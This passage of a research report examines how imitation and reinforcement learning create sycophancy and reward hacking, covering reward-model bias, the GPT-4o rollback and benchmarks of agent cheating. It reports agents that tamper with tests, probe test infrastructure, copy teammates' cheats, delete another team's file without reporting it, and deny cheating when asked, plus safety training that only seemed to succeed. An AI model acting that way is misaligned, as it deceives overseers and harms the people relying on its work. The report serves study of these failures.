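Experiments that plant a cue in demonstrations and then measure reliance on it before and after RL are hard to find, as are experiments that run the stages in the opposite order. Suitable data already exist. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 4,038 restaurant reviews in which every review that mentions ambiance is positive and every other review is negative. Another 4,279 reviews break this pattern and serve as tests. Models trained on the first set learn to predict that a review is positive when it mentions ambiance.

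Researchers could fine-tune a model on these reviews, save checkpoints after different amounts of SFT, and run RL from each one, rewarding correct sentiment judgments. One set of runs would keep the correlation, a second would mix in reviews that break it, and a third would use only reviews that don't mention ambiance. At every stage, they would measure the reliance gap by adding or removing a neutral sentence about ambiance.

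The evidence so far suggests that RL would leave the gap largely unchanged in the first and third sets. In the second, RL should shrink the gap, but more slowly when it starts from checkpoints with more SFT. If the researchers then repeated SFT on the original reviews, the gap should grow again. A control group given SFT on the reviews that break the pattern might stop relying on it sooner than the RL group, because SFT changes the model most on examples where it is confidently wrong.

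## Learned rewards and deployed models

A program can check whether an equation equals 24, but not whether advice to a grieving person is sound. For prompts like the second, developers train a reward model on human judgements and use its score as the reward. If the judges tend to prefer long, confident or agreeable answers, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and RL then makes them more common. In CoinRun the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, whereas here the spurious feature is part of the reward.

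### How a reward model learns to favour agreement

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into a reward $r$ is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

$$\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. If raters choose $y$ 60% of the time, the fitted difference in reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41.

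Preference comparisons show which answer was chosen, but not why. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons, however many there are. Length and confidence are hard to rule out as reasons for a choice because they often accompany good answers. Thorough explanations tend to be long, and people who know the answer tend to sound sure of it.

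With agreement, the raters themselves may be biased. Shapira and colleagues measure this with pairs in which one answer endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. Let $P$ be the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer. The bias for a prompt is the average log-odds over such pairs:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, $B$ equals the average reward of endorsing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. $B$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that for nine-tenths of endorsing answers, raters prefer the answer to a correction 60% of the time, but the remaining tenth are so bad that this falls to 1%. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet $B$ is −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections a slightly higher reward on average.

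Collecting more judgements removes random disagreement but not a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress could cause such a bias. If difficult working conditions persistently shift raters' choices in one direction, the shift remains in the average, even if each rater judges independently. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data yet on whether it happens.

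Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement with a false belief because the agreeing answer seems kinder or because the raters hold the same belief. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person is the most likely to share the misconception. Users who click a chatbot's thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own prompts.

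### What RL does with the bias

The covariance rule described earlier becomes simpler when the KL penalty is strong. Let $p$ be the starting policy's rate of agreeing with a false belief, and $d$ the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. RL then changes the rate by approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d}{\beta}.$$

Shapira and colleagues call $d>0$ the mean-gap condition. With $p=0.3$, $d=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, agreement with false beliefs rises by about two percentage points. If the starting policy agrees with them only 1% of the time, the same reward raises the rate by a tenth of a point. A slightly biased reward therefore increases agreement very little when imitation has already made the policy reliably truthful, at least while the penalty is strong.

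They looked for the gap in three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from a sycophancy benchmark in which a user suggests an answer or questions the model's first one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and this proportion was similar across model sizes. Part of the gap may reflect style, since the instruction to support the user could also make answers more encouraging or less hedged.

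The next experiment used the reward without further training. The researchers sampled several answers from a model trained with SFT and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N. Sampling more answers made sycophancy more likely in the chosen answer on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the other prompts. An average over all prompts would therefore hide part of the effect.

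The SFT model was more sycophantic after PPO. This comparison matters most for reinforcement fine-tuning, but it involves only one pair of models and doesn't isolate agreement from everything else that PPO changed. The best-of-N result is better evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of change.

To stop RL from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In this report's notation, the smallest sufficient penalty is

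$$k=\max\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right),$$

where $M_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's agreeing answers and $M_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. If every agreeing answer earns exactly 0.5 more than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty can also be positive when agreement has the lower average reward. In the earlier example where one answer in ten with the feature earned 1 and all answers without it earned 0.2, the average difference was −0.1, but at $\beta=0.25$ the required penalty is 0.26.

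Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty produces the one closest to the policy ordinary RL would produce, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty doesn't reduce agreement below its level after imitation. If the SFT model endorses false beliefs 30% of the time, so does the corrected policy, and lowering that rate would take a larger penalty. A penalty of either size requires a way to detect agreement during training, and a policy could learn to endorse a belief through emphasis or omission that the detector misses.

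### When removing one bias strengthens another

Developers have long tried to stop reward models from favouring long answers. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one such bias can strengthen another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. A small invented example shows how this follows from the exponential formula.

Suppose the starting policy gives long, hedged answers 40% of the time and short, confident ones 40% of the time. Long, confident answers and short, hedged answers make up 10% each. The reward model adds 0.5 for length and 0.5 for confidence, though neither makes an answer better, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The developers then remove the reward for length.

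| | Long answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 50% |
| RL with both biases | 73% | 73% |
| RL with only the confidence bias | 27% | 88% |

Removing the reward for length made confident answers more common, even though the reward for confidence did not change. Rewarding length had made confident answers less common because most long answers were hedged. If length and confidence had been independent in the starting policy, 88% of answers would have been confident with or without the reward for length. Whether correcting a reward has side effects can therefore depend on the habits the policy learned through imitation.

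Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, so the result doesn't depend on which policy they later train. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the testers know the true reward. Testers can tell these outcomes apart by training a policy or selecting answers with the corrected reward, then measuring the true reward and the other suspect features in the resulting answers.

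The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO and a public reward model. Some runs subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
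| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that confidence carried no information about correctness. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. RL without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear that the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher was involved. Hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty would remove some of them even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. Shorter answers also leave the model less room to recall relevant facts before committing to an answer, which could lower accuracy on its own. A run with the length penalty and a reward model whose scores didn't depend on confidence would help to separate these explanations. Whichever is right, the developer still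 has answers that are shorter, as intended, but less accurate.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published method for removing the correlation between reward and length. Across a whole benchmark, the method reduced the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original. RL and best-of-N compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that affects what a policy learns.

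Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that one bias had been removed without another growing. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of those five the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the work. The same concern applies to the tool-necessity reward, which discourages pointless searches, because it penalises one habit at a time.

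Length and sycophancy may also interact. The researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users thought the poster was in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Telling people that they have behaved badly seems to take more explanation, so a length penalty could lead models to agree more often. It didn't measurably do so in the GRPO experiment.

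### Imitation can raise agreement too

SFT alone can make a model more agreeable, as RL on a biased reward can. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) showed this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models, rewrote the models' replies in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the result.

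They then asked each model factual and medical questions, sometimes adding a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. On unmodified questions, the warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

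Greater reliance on the user's false belief accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points, because the warm models were already less accurate than the originals when the user expressed no belief. The rest is a general loss of reliability rather than ability, since the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test.

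To test whether fine-tuning alone could cause this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. This suggests that the warm style caused the effect, rather than fine-tuning itself.

The demonstrations were supposed to change only the style. If the rewriting did preserve the content, the models were never trained to endorse false beliefs. The link between warmth and agreement would then have come from earlier training, and SFT for warmth would have increased agreement as well. In support of this, instructing two of the original models to be warm also increased their errors, though less consistently. But the rewriting could also have added some validation of the user, which the models would then have imitated.

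All five models had already learned to follow instructions, and developers often use RL for part of that training. The experiment therefore shows that a later imitation stage can make a model more sycophantic without any reward, but not that imitation would do so in a model that had never had RL. It also challenges the usual assumption that developers should look for the cause in the reward when sycophancy increases after an update.

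### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

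OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models with SFT on ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and then with RL on a combination of reward signals. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreement.

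The formula shows how adding a useful signal could have this result. In an invented example, the main signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 lower than a correction, while user ratings score it 0.5 higher. The starting policy agrees 30% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.25. With both signals unchanged, RL lowers agreement to 11% if the main signal has 80% of the weight, but raises it to 39% if the main signal has 40%.

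OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small trial with users went well, so the company launched the update. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. If users reward agreement, a trial that measures their approval will favour the same fault that the reward encourages, and so miss it.

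The case is good evidence that a proxy for quality can cause harm in a product with a very large number of users, but it is weaker evidence about RL. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including changes to memory and data freshness. The company published no comparison between the SFT model and the model after RL, or between versions with and without the new signal. These comparisons matter because, given Ibrahim and colleagues' result, a change to the demonstrations that made the model warmer could have contributed to the same behaviour.

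### A wrong reward or an ambiguous goal?

Agents that write code or manage files can also exploit a reward by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests that check their work. Developers call this reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

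Two kinds of training could lead to this. In one, the reward wrongly counted only the space freed, so an agent that deleted another team's files earned at least as much as one that chose carefully. In the other, the reward correctly penalised deleting files that someone needed, but no training task contained such files. "Delete the largest file" and "delete the largest file that nobody needs" therefore earned the same reward in every task, which left the goal ambiguous, as in CoinRun.

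A wrong reward and an ambiguous goal need different remedies. The developer has to fix a wrong reward, because more training on it gives the policy more opportunities to discover what it scores too highly. When the goal is ambiguous, the developer can keep the reward but has to add tasks in which the two rules lead to different results. Adding those tasks under the wrong reward would make matters worse, because the agent would learn that deleting other people's files earns reward. Sycophancy that comes from a reward model is a case of a wrong reward, since the reward model gives a false answer a higher score than a true one.

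A policy that hacks its reward during RL may have learned about the hack at an earlier stage. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined such a case in a November 2025 paper on reward hacking in the company's production training. Their model learned about the hacks from text before RL, and RL then rewarded it for using them. The order matters because RL can reinforce only what the policy tries, and a policy trained on text about a hack is more likely to try it.

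MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that later safety training could appear to have worked when it hadn't. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the training succeeded on prompts like those it used, but misaligned behaviour persisted on agentic tasks. This resembles the brake-light problem because the tests with reassuring results were the ones most similar to training.

Another of their experiments used a training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable, to keep the model from connecting it with worse behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection at an earlier stage by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents, which said that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their training tasks. The documents did not protect the model against the wider misalignment that followed from reward hacking. Training on text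 before RL can apparently teach a model a hack more easily than it can control what the model learns from being rewarded for that hack, though these results come from different models and set-ups.

### What cheating rates can and can't reveal

Public tests now measure how often deployed agents cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a reward-hacking benchmark that tests 20 models in 25 scenarios. The benchmark's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on it, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

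| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences this large show that heavy cheating is avoidable. Even within one company, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. But the models differ in size, pretraining text, demonstrations, rewards and safety training, so we can't tell from the ranking which of these caused the gaps. A model could have a low rate because RL never rewarded cheating, because SFT had taught it to respect limits, or because a later stage suppressed a habit that RL had created.

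The UK government's AI Security Institute has also found cheating in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three successive OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute thinks training methods, including alignment training, strongly affect cheating and that capability alone doesn't explain it. That is plausible, but it doesn't identify which training method or stage is responsible.

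Asking the models about their attempted cheating doesn't help much. In AISI's tests, they didn't always admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI suggests that some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. If so, part of the measured cheating comes from an ambiguous goal rather than learned reward exploitation.

The rates also depend on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, totaling 1,518 runs. With the original prompt, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Stricter prompts, which listed forbidden actions and threatened failure, reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure, so suppressing one shortcut made another relatively more common,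 as with length and confidence. Four models cheated more under stricter prompts, but each had only 23 runs per prompt, so some of those increases could be due to chance.

Other agents' behavior can change the rate even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. No training took place between these conditions, so a single model's cheating rate can be low or very high depending on what it has just read.

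Collections of complaints are even harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, of which a language model labelled 328 as sycophancy and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't turn them into rates without knowing how many tasks went well. But they show that users run into these problems in ordinary work, not only in tests designed to provoke them.

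Even when we know how models were trained, comparing them may not show what caused their differences. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines a different habit, answering factual questions instead of leaving them unanswered. It compares ordinary instruction-following models with models that learned long reasoning through SFT or RL. Its accuracy figures cover only questions that all models of the same size attempted.

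| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ordinary | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SFT on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, RL for reasoning | 103 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, SFT on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, RL for reasoning | 63 | 17.1% |

Both 14-billion-parameter reasoning models almost stopped leaving questions unanswered, and neither became more accurate, so their behaviour alone does not reveal which one learned by imitation. The demonstrations for the SFT models came from DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through RL. Imitation can therefore pass on a habit that RL strengthened in another model, without any reward for that habit appearing in the imitating model's own training record.
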